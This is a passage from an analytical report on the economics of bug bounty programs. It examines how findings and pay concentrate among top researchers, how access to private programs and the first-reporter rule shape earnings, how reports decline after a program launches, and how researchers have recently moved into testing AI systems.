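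None of the bounty datasets covers everything that researchers find. Counting only paid reports leaves out programs that offer no money. Grossklags said at a US Federal Trade Commission conference that a third of HackerOne's public programs paid nothing but received 20% of all contributions (FTC transcript, 2016). Maillart and colleagues also had to exclude 45 public programs that did not disclose their rewards in detail.

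Private programs are probably a more important omission. Because they favour people with a track record, including them would probably raise the top researchers' share of a platform's total. Findings could still be divided more evenly within a private program than within a public one, because fewer beginners take part.

### Whether a small elite finds most flaws

In Ellis and colleagues' data, the top 7% of researchers had only 39% of the bounties. The claim that a small elite finds most flaws is therefore false for this data, if "a small elite" means the top 5% and "most" means more than half. Maillart and colleagues' exponent implies a share of about 31% for the top 5%. They conclude that no single researcher can find most of the bugs in a program.

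Under the formula, the top 5% of researchers account for about 44% of findings in Hata and colleagues' data. The claim could still be true there if many repeat findings are missing from the lists of names. It is narrowly false for Wooyun, where the top 6% submitted half of the reports.

Mozilla probably meets the standard. Forty-nine of its reporters, or about 5%, reported at least 20 flaws each. Together they reported at least 980, or 47% of the flaws with a known reporter, and their share is probably higher because many of them reported more than 20. But Mozilla's own organisation found a third of the flaws, so some of these reporters may be staff whose job is to look for them. Under the formula, the top 5% of reporters account for about 46% of the flaws in Linux, 41% in PHP and 17% in Apache.

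A small share of researchers almost certainly submits most of the reports on Open Bug Bounty, where the log-normal curve puts the top 5% at about 80% of the total. This is weak evidence about programs where flaws are harder to find and scanners are less useful.

In all of these figures, a minor flaw counts as much as a critical one. According to Trail of Bits, the top researchers in Ellis and colleagues' data also reported the most critical flaws. On Wooyun, the productive group's flaws were slightly more severe on average. Weighting findings by severity would therefore raise the top researchers' share, though perhaps not by much on Wooyun.

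### The age of the evidence

Most of these data are about ten years old. Those from Wooyun, Hata and colleagues, and Maillart and colleagues end between 2014 and early 2016, and those from Open Bug Bounty end in 2017. Ellis and colleagues' chapter came out in 2018, so its data must be older. Only the open-source records continue into 2021, and many of the flaws in them date from the 2000s.

Bug bounties were much smaller then. HackerOne counted 92,194 valid reports in the year to June 2026, about 22 times the total in Ellis and colleagues' data for HackerOne and Facebook combined. All six datasets also predate today's bug-finding agents, which are AI systems that search for flaws and draft reports with little human help. Open Bug Bounty may be the best guide to their effect, because its top researchers already relied on automation.

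## Why a few researchers pull ahead

Since findings are concentrated even where bounties play little part, much of the explanation must be that researchers differ in skill, available time and tools. Bounty programs can widen these differences by paying only the first person to report a flaw and by inviting people with good records to private programs.

### Skill and specialisation

Hata and colleagues used their records of 82 programs to look for distinct types of researcher. They took the 826 people who had earned bounties in more than one program and compared how many each had earned in 14 of the busier programs. Their method, archetypal analysis, finds a few extreme profiles and treats every real person as a mixture of them. It produced three:

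- The occasional researcher has a few bounties, usually from a large company such as Yahoo, AT&T or Facebook.
- The product specialist reports to Chromium (the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser) and Mozilla, and sometimes to GitHub.
- The generalist reports to many programs, but not to Chromium or Mozilla.

Most people resembled the occasional researcher. Among the active ones, generalists outnumbered specialists.

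Hata and colleagues then tried to survey the active researchers, but found email addresses for only nine, seven of whom replied. The generalists took at most six hours to find and report a flaw. Most of the specialists took between one and seven days, though one reported a few hours of work and days or weeks of computer time. In follow-up answers, specialists said they worked several hours a week while their computers ran constantly, so their tools may contribute as much to their advantage as their patience does.

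Seven answers are too few to establish how long either kind of work takes. The split between the groups is also unclear, because Hata and colleagues describe three specialists and four generalists, but their results table shows answers from four specialists and three generalists.

A researcher could pull ahead as a specialist, by learning things about one product that few rivals know, or as a generalist, by learning to spot a new kind of flaw and looking for it in dozens of programs. The most productive HackerOne researchers in Ellis and colleagues' data reported to nearly five programs each, which looks more like the generalist's approach.

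Experience also seems to help. *The Simple Economics of an External Shock* (Zrahia, Gandal and colleagues, 2022) found that 71–76% of Bugcrowd's newcomers dropped out between their first and second years, after which the dropout rate fell to 30–35%. Among those who stayed, the share of valid reports that earned money rose every year.

Learning could explain that rise, but so could dropouts and access to private programs. If the least successful people leave, the average improves even when nobody gets better. People who stay also gain access to private programs, where they face fewer rivals. In spring 2019, 57% of valid reports to Bugcrowd's private programs earned money, compared with 20% to 22% in public ones.

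### Hours, and who can spare them

The table below gives the full breakdown of weekly hours from HackerOne's 2025 survey. The third column is a rough estimate of how the total hours are divided, based on an assumed average for each band.

| Weekly hours | Share of respondents | Assumed average | Share of all hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 4% | 0.5 | under 1% |
| 1 to 9 | 31% | 5 | 8% |
| 10 to 19 | 21% | 14.5 | 15% |
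| 20 to 29 | 15% | 24.5 | 18% |
| 30 to 39 | 7% | 34.5 | 12% |
| 40 or more | 22% | 45 | 48% |

If everyone found flaws at the same rate per hour, the busiest 22% would find nearly half of them. That is not far below the top 20%'s share of 54% to 64% in the older bounty data, so differences in hours could account for much of the broad gap between active and occasional researchers.

Long hours alone cannot explain the highest earnings. Even if the busiest 5% worked 80 hours a week, they would put in only about 18% of the total hours, but HackerOne's top 100, an estimated 5% of earners, received 39% of the money. The top earner made 78 times the median but could not have worked 78 times as long, because the median respondent worked at least ten hours a week.

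The survey answers are also hard to interpret. HackerOne's question, as printed, asks about hours spent hacking "on another platform", so some people may have left out their work on HackerOne itself. High earnings may also lead people to spend more hours hacking, since those who earn well from bounties can afford to give up other work.

Bounty researchers risk spending long hours searching without pay. *Bounty Everything* (Ellis and Stevens, 2022), which draws on interviews with researchers, describes bounty work as piecework, without the job security or access that a company's own security staff have. Companies also set very different terms for paying for a flaw. Someone with savings, low living costs or no dependants can bear that risk more easily than an equally skilled person with a family to support.

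Living costs seem to matter. Bugcrowd's founder, Casey Ellis, told Popular Science's *How digital bounty hunters search for software bugs* that many of the company's researchers were men aged 18 to 25 from places such as India, South America and the Philippines. Matt Tait, a security researcher who used to work for the British government, had never heard of anyone leaving a cybersecurity job to hunt bounties full-time for the money. A bounty that is modest for a salaried engineer in London can support someone for much longer where living costs are lower. This affects who puts in the hours, but no direct evidence shows how much it adds to the concentration of findings and earnings.

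### How a small lead in speed becomes a large lead in pay

Suppose two researchers look for the same 100 flaws, each worth $1,000, and start each search at the same time. One takes an average of nine hours to find a flaw and the other takes ten. If the program paid both for every flaw they found, the faster one would earn about 11% more per hour.

Under the first-reporter rule, the result depends on how much luck affects each search. If search times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of s hours, the faster researcher's chance of being first is

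P(first) = Φ(1/(s√2))

where 1 is the lead in hours and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The expected earnings are:

| Standard deviation of search time | Faster researcher | Slower researcher | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No variation | $100,000 | $0 | — |
| 30 minutes | $92,000 | $8,000 | 12 |
| 1 hour | $76,000 | $24,000 | 3.2 |
| 2 hours | $64,000 | $36,000 | 1.8 |
| 4 hours | $57,000 | $43,000 | 1.3 |

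With a standard deviation of one hour, the researcher who is 11% faster earns more than three times as much as the rival. The gap widens as more researchers compete. Against nine rivals who each take ten hours on average, the faster researcher would be first to about 34 of the flaws and each rival to about seven, a ratio of nearly five to one.

A head start has the same effect as working faster. If two researchers both take ten hours but one starts an hour earlier, they would divide the money exactly as if they had started together and that researcher had taken nine hours.

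In practice, the race to find a flaw can be very short. In the US government's first bounty program, Hack the Pentagon, a participant found a flaw 13 minutes after the start, according to Popular Science. HackerOne said in 2019 that researchers found the first valid flaw within 24 hours in 77% of program launches.

Zrahia and colleagues found that Bugcrowd had 72% more active researchers in March to May 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, than in the same months of 2019. They attribute the increase to people who had lost their jobs or were on leave.

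Valid reports rose from 9,525 to 25,864, but the share that earned money fell from 36% to 16%, so paid reports rose only from about 3,400 to about 4,100. The average payment per valid report fell by two thirds, to $122, mostly because so many of the extra reports were duplicates.

Newcomers probably bore most of this loss, because few of them had access to private programs. In spring 2020, 7% of valid reports to public programs earned money, compared with 37% of those to private programs. A year later, the people who had joined that spring submitted 89% fewer reports. Earlier groups of newcomers had cut their submissions by 43% to 62% in their second year.

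The first-reporter rule has little effect where researchers find different flaws. Someone who spends a week on a flaw that nobody else would have found for a year isn't competing to report it first. The rule also barely magnifies a small lead when luck dominates, as the bottom row of the table shows. It therefore explains who gets paid for common flaws better than it explains who finds rare ones.

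### Teams and shared tools

Chinese bounty platforms let researchers register as a team and receive awards together. *Study Club, Labor Union or Start-Up* (Piao, Hrle and colleagues, 2025) collected rankings from 85 of these platforms and identified about 2,100 teams and 5,900 researchers, 46% of whom belonged to a team. Piao's lecture slides on the same study, *Vulnerability Research & Bug Bounty* (2025), report that team members were 2.47 times as productive as people working alone.

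Most teams (87%) had fewer than ten members, but the largest had 553 and was active on 62 of the 85 platforms.

Interviews with 18 researchers suggest several ways a team could raise output. Members share notes, practice systems for trying out attacks, and scripts that automate parts of a search. About 80% of interviewees believed teams helped them gain skills and knowledge. Teams also bargain with programs. One interviewee described teams uniting against programs that deliberately downgrade a flaw's severity to pay less for it. This kind of bargaining can raise members' earnings even if they don't find more flaws.

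Productive people may be more likely to join teams, or teams may recruit them. But not every team selects for talent. One interviewee joined a group with no exceptionally skilled members and valued it as a place to improve together. Following the same people before and after they joined a team would show how much of the 2.47 figure comes from teamwork.

Teams explain only a modest part of the concentration, even if teamwork causes the entire average gap in findings between researchers in teams and those who work alone. If everyone within each group were equally productive, the 46% of researchers in teams would make about 68% of the findings. The gap between a researcher with one finding and a researcher with 40 is much wider than the average gap between the two groups.

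Teams also seem to matter less elsewhere. *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022) describes bounty teams as still quite rare compared with solo researchers. One team that Bugcrowd profiled began with small collaborations and now works together mainly at live and other special events, which usually require an invitation.

### From reputation to invitations

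HackerOne invites researchers to private programs based on their reputation and two other scores, Signal and Impact, which reflect how reliable and how serious their reports are. HackerOne's *90 Day Leaderboard* describes a ranking for invitations that multiplies a researcher's reputation by their percentile on each of the other two scores.

Multiplying the three scores widens the gaps between researchers. A researcher with 500 reputation points and a 90th-percentile rank on both other scores gets 500 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 405. Someone with 250 points at the 50th percentile on both gets 62.5. The first researcher has twice the reputation and 1.8 times the percentile on each of the other scores, but about 6.5 times the ranking score.

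Invitations to private programs can then lead to more invitations. Private programs often pay better. Bugcrowd's *How to get invited to private bounty programs*, for example, says that its own typically offer higher payouts and less competition than its public programs. HackerOne's *Reputation* says that larger bounties and more critical flaws earn more points, so the same skill builds reputation faster in a program that pays well. A falling reputation reduces the number of reports a researcher may submit.

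According to HackerOne's *Invitations*, HackerOne checks daily whether a private program has received enough reports in the past 30 days, and invites more researchers if it hasn't. Lower-ranked researchers may therefore have to wait if the first group submits enough reports. When HackerOne began using Signal and Impact as well as reputation, it said the change would make top researchers more likely to receive invitations.

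Bugcrowd's *Demystifying private invitations for hackers* describes a similar system, in which invitations depend on a researcher's skills and the number, severity and accuracy of their valid submissions. When a new program launches, Bugcrowd invites a small group first. Its members get a head start, which helps them under the first-reporter rule.

Some vendors add their own tier. GitHub's private VIP program, for example, is open only to researchers who have earned at least $20,000 and meet other conditions (GitHub, 2023). The median earner on HackerOne made $13,800 from all programs in the year to June 2025.

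Live events concentrate money in the same way. Google held four invitation-only events in 2025:

| Event | Reports | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo (AI) | over 70 | over $400,000 |
| Sunnyvale (Cloud) | 130 | $1,600,000 |
| Las Vegas | 77 | $380,000 |
| Mexico City | 107 | $566,000 |

The events paid about $2.9 million in total, roughly 17% of all the bounties Google paid that year. The Sunnyvale event paid an average of $12,300 per report, and its rewards equaled 44% of what Google's Cloud program paid in 2025. Google does not say how many people attended or how it divided the money. Some attendees would probably have found the same flaws at home, so the events may have had more effect on when and where Google paid them than on how much they earned.

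Newcomers can gain access to private programs. Bugcrowd requires an accuracy rate of 75%, four valid findings (duplicates count) and at least one original finding of moderate severity or higher, which may come from an unpaid program. Researchers must also verify their identity or pass a background check. Meeting these criteria doesn't guarantee an invitation. HackerOne has also invited people who solve practice challenges.

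Bugcrowd's matching system uses only the past 180 days of activity, so older successes stop helping and newcomers have a chance to catch up. But it also favours people who can work without long breaks, so researchers with less free time may get less access.

Platforms also have good reasons to be selective. Bugcrowd's security chief says in TechNadu's *Bug Bounty Programs* that organisations use private programs to limit risk, and a record of accurate reports is a sensible way to decide whom to trust. Researchers seem to care little about reputation for its own sake. Akgul and colleagues found it to be one of their least important motivations.

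### Whether reviewers favour known researchers

Reputation may also help in borderline verdicts, judging by 259 pairs of similar HackerOne reports that Zheng and colleagues compared. The reports were publicly disclosed, and both in each pair concerned the same kind of flaw.

The researcher with the higher reputation got the better verdict in 60% of the pairs, and the one with the lower reputation did in 25%. In the remaining 15%, the two had equal scores. Excluding ties, the higher-reputation researcher did better in 70% of pairs, compared with the roughly 50% expected if reputation and verdicts were unrelated.

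In a second test, Zheng and colleagues trained a language model to predict verdicts from the reports. Among reports the model classified as invalid, human reviewers had accepted 59% of those from researchers with above-median reputations, but only 31% of those from other researchers. Zheng and colleagues conclude that reviewers are more lenient towards established researchers.

Another explanation is that reputation tracks quality that the text doesn't show. A report may rely on a screenshot or video, which the model couldn't assess, and an experienced researcher may answer a reviewer's questions better. Reviewers who ignored names would then still accept more of that researcher's reports.

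The numbers in the second test fit this explanation. The published error rates imply that reviewers accepted about 93% of reports from the high-reputation group and 79% of those from the low-reputation group. The table below shows what would happen to 1,000 reports from each group if the model made mistakes at the same rate in both. In the table, the model rejects 4.5% of the reports that reviewers accepted and 39% of those they rejected, which are the approximate averages across the two groups.

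| | High reputation | Low reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers accepted | 927 | 791 |
| of which the model rejected | 42 | 36 |
| Reviewers rejected | 73 | 209 |
| of which the model also rejected | 28 | 82 |
| Share of the model's rejections that reviewers had accepted | about 60% | about 30% |

This reproduces almost the whole gap without any extra leniency in borderline cases. The 59% and 31% figures therefore add little to the fact that reviewers accept more reports from people with high reputations, which could reflect quality, bias or both.

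Another problem with the pairs is that Zheng and colleagues matched reports by their text and type of flaw but not by program, and programs differ in what they accept. Their main example compares a report to Palo Alto Software from someone with 8,342 points with a report to Kubernetes, an open-source project, from someone with 44. Both reports concern clickjacking, in which an attacker tricks people into clicking on a hidden page. Palo Alto Software fixed the problem, while Kubernetes replied that the flaw exposed no sensitive action. The two programs could have reached these verdicts even if neither considered the researcher's reputation.

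The scores came from researchers' profiles and may include points earned from the report in question or after it. Zheng and colleagues also counted missing scores as zero. Reviewers may well favour people they know, but this evidence cannot show how often.

### Ability or access

Differences in skill, hours and tools are enough to make findings highly concentrated. Maillart and colleagues' HackerOne data came only from public programs, which anyone could enter, and the top 20% of researchers still made an estimated 54% of the findings. Anyone can also look for flaws in Linux or Firefox without a platform's invitation.

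Access to private programs probably matters more for pay, because they account for nearly 80% of the money on Bugcrowd. At the 2019 rates, ten valid reports would earn about six payments in private programs and two in public ones. But these rates include programs that never pay for reports, and if more of those are public, the real difference is smaller.

A rough calculation shows how the causes might combine to produce HackerOne's 78-to-1 gap between the top earner and the median. Working 45 hours a week instead of 14.5 gives about three times the hours. Moving from public to private programs multiplies the share of valid reports that earn money by about 2.7, if Bugcrowd's rates apply. Together, these make a factor of about eight, so a further factor of about nine would have to come from finding more flaws per hour, finding more serious ones and working for programs that pay more. Skill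 and access both affect all three, so this remaining factor isn't a measure of ability.

Private programs may not always increase concentration. Public programs fell from nearly 29% of Bugcrowd's active programs in 2017 to 12% in 2021, yet Zrahia and colleagues found that the top 100 researchers' share of yearly payouts fell from 43% in 2017 to 23% in 2020. The number of researchers was growing, so the top 100 were a smaller fraction of them, and the new private programs may have spread invitations more widely.

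The 23% is hard to reconcile with the 44% that *Platform Openness* gives for the 100 best-paid researchers over nine years. Over several years, a fixed group of 100 can't earn a larger share than the weighted average of the shares earned by each year's 100 highest earners. Zrahia and colleagues may have chosen the yearly groups by platform rank instead of earnings, which would make the fall in concentration less certain.

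Ability in the broad sense, including time and tools, probably explains most of the concentration in findings. Access explains more of the concentration in pay, though nobody has measured how much. This is hard to measure because platforms invite people who are already successful, so a simple comparison of invited and uninvited researchers mixes the effects of ability and access.

Data on who was invited to private programs and when, linked to their later reports and earnings, would help separate the effects of skill and access. Researchers with 74% and 76% accuracy are about equally good, but only those above Bugcrowd's 75% threshold qualify for private programs. If their earnings then diverge, access is the likely reason. HackerOne's change to its invitation formula allows a similar comparison, because it altered some researchers' chances of an invitation without changing their skill.

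Experiments would give a clearer answer. A platform could fill part of the first group for each new program by random draw from everyone who qualifies, then compare the later earnings of those chosen with those of qualified people who weren't. To test for favouritism in verdicts, it could hide the researcher's name and scores from reviewers for a random half of reports. If the gap in acceptance rates between high- and low-reputation researchers were smaller in that half, the difference would measure how much seeing the name and scores affects verdicts.

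## Why attention moves to newly launched programs

An early invitation to a program is valuable because flaws are usually easiest to find just after launch. Walshe and Simpson calculated in *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs* that HackerOne programs averaged 0.43 valid reports a day up to early 2019, but that a new program could receive as many as 20. The delivery company Postmates paid $26,124 for 75 flaws within a week of launching its program.

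Walshe and Simpson suggest that researchers may be switching to new programs in search of easy flaws. If so, older programs lose attention each time a new one opens. But the surge of activity on new programs could also come from people who are new to the platform or had been inactive, in which case older programs lose no attention.

### How discoveries fall after a launch

Maillart and colleagues measured the decline in their 35 public HackerOne programs. They adjusted the counts so that large and small programs were comparable, took the median across programs at each age and fitted a curve. Discoveries fell roughly as t^(−0.4), where t is the time since launch:

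| Month after launch | Discoveries compared with month 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 76% |
| 6 | 49% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 12 | 37% |
| 24 | 28% |

With the margin of error, the figure for month 10 is 36% to 44%. A program's monthly discoveries fall quickly at first and then slowly, dropping 24% between the first and second months and another 24% over the whole of the second year. This is consistent with Walshe and Simpson's charts of six programs, four of which (Airbnb, Sony, Coinbase and PayPal) had an early burst of reports followed by a roughly constant rate.

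Of the discoveries made over two years, Maillart and colleagues' curve puts only about 15% in the first month and half in the first seven and a half months. This is too flat to support their claim that the peak in the first weeks accounts for most discoveries. Individual programs can also differ greatly from the median. Discoveries stayed almost constant at Twitter and peaked months after launch at the Russian social network VKontakte.

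Bug bounty discoveries decline more slowly than an old rule from software testing predicts. Under that rule, discoveries fall as 1/t, so month 10 would bring only 10% as many as month 1. Maillart and colleagues suggest that the decline is slower because people put off tasks and because active researchers attract others.

The curve alone doesn't show that flaws become harder to find. Maillart and colleagues describe it as a falling probability of finding bugs, but they counted discoveries and had no data on hours spent searching. Discoveries would also fall if half the researchers left after a month and the rest kept finding flaws as easily as before.

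### Why moving on can pay

To explain why researchers might leave, Maillart and colleagues modelled the expected payoff from a researcher's kth find as

U_k = P_k × R_k

where P_k is the chance of making that find and R_k is the total reward by then. Each further find is less likely than the last, but the total reward grows. The payoff rises only if the reward grows faster than the chance falls.

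They estimated both quantities twice, first for a researcher's finds within one program and then for the same researchers' finds across all programs:

| | Chance, P_k | Total reward, R_k | Payoff, U_k | Payoff at k = 10, if k = 1 gives 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within one program | k^(−1.85) | k^1.40 | k^(−0.45) | 0.35 |
| Across all programs | k^(−1.05) | k^1.24 | k^0.19 | 1.55 |

Within one program, a tenth find is about one seventieth as likely as a first, while the total reward is 25 times as large. The product is 0.35, so the extra money doesn't make up for the lower chance. Across all programs, a tenth find is about one eleventh as likely as a first and the total reward is 17 times as large. That product is 1.55, so the larger reward outweighs the lower chance.

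Maillart and colleagues argue that researchers move to new programs because each person's particular skills and habits of thought reveal a limited number of flaws in any one product. After finding those, a researcher can learn a new approach, but it is usually easier to use the old one on a new target.

The payoff across programs rises only if it includes money the researcher has already earned. Within one program, the formula implies that the tenth find alone pays about 3.4 times as much as the first (10^1.40 − 9^1.40). If only the reward for the latest find counts, the payoff falls in both cases, reaching 0.05 within one program and 0.19 across all programs at k = 10. Moving still looks better, because the payoff across programs is 3.9 times the payoff within one program on this calculation and 4.4 times when total rewards count.

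A more serious problem is that P_k appears to be the share of researchers who ever reach k finds, not the chance that someone who already has several will find another. If so, about 28% of people with one paid report in a program go on to a second, but 84% of those with ten go on to an eleventh. The falling payoff describes a typical newcomer's prospects, and someone with ten finds may have good reason to stay.

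The model also leaves out the effort of searching, including the time it takes to learn a new target. Suppose a researcher finds ten flaws in the first month of any program, and their own monthly finds then decline as t^(−0.4), where t is the number of the month in that program. Ten months in one program would yield 57 flaws, while moving to a new program every month would yield 100. If learning each new target took 43% of the month, the two strategies would yield the same number. Moving every month therefore suits generalists better than product specialists.

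Programs could try to keep researchers by paying more for later finds. To keep the payoff within one program from falling, the total reward for k flaws would have to grow as k^1.85. The tenth flaw would then pay about 12.5 times as much as the first, instead of 3.4 times.

### Whether new programs draw reports away from old ones

Maillart and colleagues also tested whether existing programs receive fewer reports when new ones open. Their regression estimates a program's monthly reports from the number of launches that month, the program's age, its average bounty and the popularity of the organisation's website. It uses 1,212 observations, each covering one program for one month. The 35 programs in the payoff analysis could have supplied at most 945 between December 2013 and February 2016, so the regression must cover more programs or a longer period.

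Each launch went with about 1.2 to 2.3 fewer reports that month at each existing program, depending on the version of the regression. The 2.3 comes from a version that lets the loss vary with the existing program's age, and it applies only to a program that has just opened. The table shows the estimated change at other ages, with and without an adjustment for lasting differences between programs:

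| Age of existing program | Without adjustment | With adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | −2.2 | −1.2 |
| 6 months | −1.7 | −0.8 |
| 12 months | −1.0 | −0.3 |
| 24 months | +0.2 | +0.6 |

Maillart and colleagues had expected older programs to lose more researchers to new launches, because those programs should have fewer easy flaws left, but they found the opposite. Their hypothesis that launches reduce reports at existing programs held in every version of the analysis. They found only weak support for their hypothesis that better-paying new programs draw away more reports. An extra $100 in the average bounty at new programs was associated with about three fewer reports at each existing program, but the estimate was statistically significant in only one version.

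They suggest the third hypothesis may have failed because the regression counts reports lost, and older programs have fewer to lose. As a rough check, their decay curve implies that if a launch took the same percentage of reports from every program, a year-old program would lose 37% as many as a one-month-old program. The estimates in the table imply 47% without the adjustment and 28% with it, which is consistent with a roughly equal percentage loss.

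The apparent gains at 24 months are probably an artefact of the regression, which makes the loss shrink by the same amount every month until it becomes a gain. Alternatively, the people who remain in older programs may be specialists with fewer other programs to move to.

The regression cannot show that launches caused the losses. Every program faces the same number of launches in a given month, so the effect of launches is hard to separate from anything else that happened that month, such as a holiday or a contest on another platform. For the same reason, the 1,212 program-months provide far fewer than 1,212 independent comparisons, so the published margins of error may be too narrow.

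The regression also does not track individual researchers. Reports to an old program may fall because its researchers moved to the new one, took a break or gave up bounty work. Tracking the same accounts before and after a launch would distinguish these possibilities.

### Evidence from HackerOne's own records

*Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) uses HackerOne's internal records from August 2014 to January 2020, which cover both private and public programs. The data include more than 3,800 monthly observations and over 50,000 valid reports. Ng worked at HackerOne, which has a commercial interest in showing that new customers don't harm existing ones.

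Sridhar and Ng criticised the earlier regression because companies might start programs when they see existing ones receiving many reports. Launches would then coincide with busy months, which would tend to hide any loss of reports at existing programs. They instead predicted launches from the number of data breaches made public in the previous nine months, reasoning that news of breaches leads companies to start programs without directly changing what researchers report to existing ones. That assumption could fail if the same news leads existing programs to raise rewards or widen their scope.

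In a simple regression, each new launch was associated with 0.04 fewer reports at each existing program. Using breaches to predict launches raised the estimated drop to 0.07, and also adjusting for lasting differences between programs raised it to 0.15, but neither of these larger estimates was statistically significant. Sridhar and Ng found no evidence that new programs reduce reports to existing ones.

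But the results don't rule out a large effect. The margin of error on the 0.07 estimate runs from a loss of about 0.22 reports per launch to a gain of 0.09. In a month with 20 launches, that range is a loss of 4.5 reports to a gain of 1.8, compared with the median program's total of only four valid reports a month.

Maillart and colleagues found a loss of at least 1.2 reports per launch, which is well outside this range. But Sridhar and Ng also count launches of private programs, which most researchers can't enter, so an average launch in their study should draw fewer people away. They note too that private programs may keep a more stable group of researchers.

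The number of researchers was also growing. Sridhar and Ng suggest that HackerOne offset the added competition by recruiting enough people and persuading them to spend enough time on the platform. They warn that this may not last if platforms run out of skilled people to recruit.

The two studies agree that programs receive fewer valid reports as they age. Sridhar and Ng found that a program received about 1.5 fewer a month with each additional year, after adjusting for lasting differences between programs. A program at the 75th percentile of age received 2.56 fewer a month than one at the 25th percentile, a large gap given the median of four. Without the adjustment, the effect of age was close to zero, so the decline is visible mainly when each program is compared with its own past.

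Higher rewards would do little to reverse this decline. Sridhar and Ng estimate an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2, meaning that a 10% higher reward brings 1% to 2% more valid reports. At that rate, doubling the average bounty would add about half a report a month and offset less than four months of ageing. The true elasticity may be higher, because Sridhar and Ng could not account for the severity of the flaws.

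Widening the scope may work better, because new code brings new flaws. Sridhar and Ng suggest this but could not test it, because they had no reliable data on scope. If many programs widened their scope as they grew older, the measured decline understates the decline that a program with an unchanged scope would see. Comparing reports before and after a program adds a new product would directly test whether widening the scope helps.

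### Most researchers work on only a few programs

Most researchers concentrate their work on a few programs, which suggests that moving to new ones doesn't pay for everyone. In *Diversity or Concentration?*, a 2016 conference poster, Huang, Siegel and colleagues studied 567 HackerOne researchers who had submitted valid reports to more than one program between November 2013 and October 2015. On average, 90% of a researcher's submissions went to the three programs where that person was most active. Among the 214 who had earned bounties in at least two programs, 96% of rewarded reports went to each researcher's top three programs.

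These averages exaggerate how focused active researchers are. Anyone who worked on only two or three programs automatically has 100% in the top three, and each person counts equally, however many reports they made. But the poster also leaves out everyone who worked on a single program, a group that made up two thirds of the researchers in Hata and colleagues' data.

Huang and colleagues also divided researchers into ten groups by reputation. Those with low reputations spread their few reports across different programs, those in the middle concentrated on their favourites, and those at the top again spread theirs across different programs. The ten leading Bugcrowd researchers in Walshe and Simpson's data had each contributed to 118 programs on average. Walshe and Simpson could find only 99 programs on the site, so the average must include private or closed ones.

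The researchers who find the most bugs are also the most likely to work across many programs. This may be both a cause and a result of their success, since successful researchers are invited to new programs. Huang and colleagues advise researchers to focus on a few programs first and branch out later, but they compared different people at different levels and did not follow anyone's career.

HackerOne, by contrast, concluded from an early analysis of more than 2,500 active researchers that loyalty to a program pays. The average program had 16 participants a month, of whom only six were repeat participants, but those six accounted for most resolved reports and an even larger share of the bounty money. Average bounties also rose with each further valid report a researcher made to the same program.

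Many people try a program briefly and leave, while a smaller group stays and produces most of the results. A researcher who has found nothing after a few weeks may do better elsewhere, but knowing the product well can be a reason to stay.

The rise in bounties is limited evidence that staying with a program raises pay. Only the most persistent or skilled people reach a tenth report, and they may have earned above-average bounties from the start. To test this, HackerOne would need to compare the same people's first and tenth bounties.

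### What researchers say they want

Akgul and colleagues asked 159 researchers to rate the importance of 15 factors in choosing a program, and converted the answers into scores. If two factors have scores a and b, the chance that a researcher rates the first above the second is a/(a + b), ignoring ties.

| Factor | Score |
|---|---|
| Scope | 0.156 |
| Expected reward | 0.120 |
| Reward table | 0.117 |
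| Familiarity with the technology | 0.113 |
| Saturation (how much attention the program has already had) | 0.047 |
| Age of the program | 0.023 |

By this formula, a researcher would rate scope above age 87% of the time and above saturation 77% of the time. The low scores for age and saturation seem to conflict with the idea that researchers move to new programs.

The interviews partly resolve the conflict. Eleven of the 24 interviewees used a program's age to judge its saturation, and 12 preferred newer programs. They wanted a good chance of finding a flaw, and a recent launch is only one sign of that. A wide scope is another, and 15 interviewees preferred larger scopes for this reason. An old program with hundreds of systems to test may therefore be more attractive than a new one with a single app.

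Six interviewees preferred older programs. Two said these programs have more experience handling reports, and another valued having more published reports to learn from. Akgul and colleagues caution that these counts don't show how common each view is, because interviewees discussed only some of the factors.

Researchers also leave programs because of bad experiences. Among the challenges they rated, poor responsiveness scored 0.130, dissatisfaction with a program's responses 0.120 and duplicates 0.078. Boredom, which included being drawn to a more interesting new program, scored 0.050. Slow replies and accumulated disputes may therefore explain some of the fall in reports to older programs, and a program could reduce both without raising its rewards.

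The survey doesn't show whether the top researchers share these priorities. About a third of respondents had found at least 100 flaws, but the published scores combine their answers with everyone else's. The ratings also reflect what people say matters to them, which may differ from how they choose programs.

### The move towards AI systems

AI products have recently given researchers a new kind of target. In HackerOne's 2025 survey, 19% of researchers worked on AI systems such as large language models, up from 9% a year earlier. The share working on web applications also rose by one percentage point, to 96%, so most of those who took up AI testing seem to have added it to their existing work.

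The result depends a lot on the question. In the same survey, 41% said they were already testing AI systems as part of their work, and 58% said they were learning AI security skills. The most popular skill was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads. Reports of this flaw rose 540% in a year.

HackerOne's platform records show a similar expansion in the year to June 2025:

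| Measure | Change in one year |
|---|---|
| Share of surveyed researchers working on AI | from 9% to 19% |
| Programs with AI in scope or a valid AI report | up 270%, to 1,121 |
| Valid AI reports | up 210% |
| Rewards for valid AI reports | up 339% |

The number of programs grew faster than the number of reports, so valid AI reports per program fell by about 16%. The average reward per report rose by about 42%. Both changes could have happened because new targets were appearing faster than researchers could test them, though companies may also have raised rewards because they were more worried about AI or because the flaws were more serious.

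Much of this work probably took place inside existing programs. The 1,121 programs were more than half of the roughly 1,950 on HackerOne, and many companies were adding AI features to products that researchers already tested. An older program can therefore give researchers something new to test, which fits Sridhar and Ng's suggestion about wider scope.

The growth may since have slowed sharply. According to HackerOne's 2026 report, valid AI reports rose by 222% over two years. The previous edition reported a 210% rise in the first of those years. If both editions used the same definitions, AI reports grew by only about 4% in the second year, when valid reports of all kinds grew by 9%. That would resemble the pattern after a program launch, with an early surge and little growth afterwards.

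The definitions may have changed, however. Sprague told Zorz that the number of programs with AI in scope had doubled in two years, which doesn't match the 270% rise in one year that HackerOne reported in 2025. The earlier count also included programs that had received a valid AI report without listing AI in their scope, which could explain some of the difference. The counts of AI reports may have a similar problem.

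The summary of the 2026 report doesn't update the 19% figure. Of the 408 researchers surveyed in summer 2026, 85% said they were building AI skills, but this can include learning to use AI tools as well as learning to test AI systems. HackerOne also warns that each year's survey uses a separate sample, so differences in who answered may explain part of any change.

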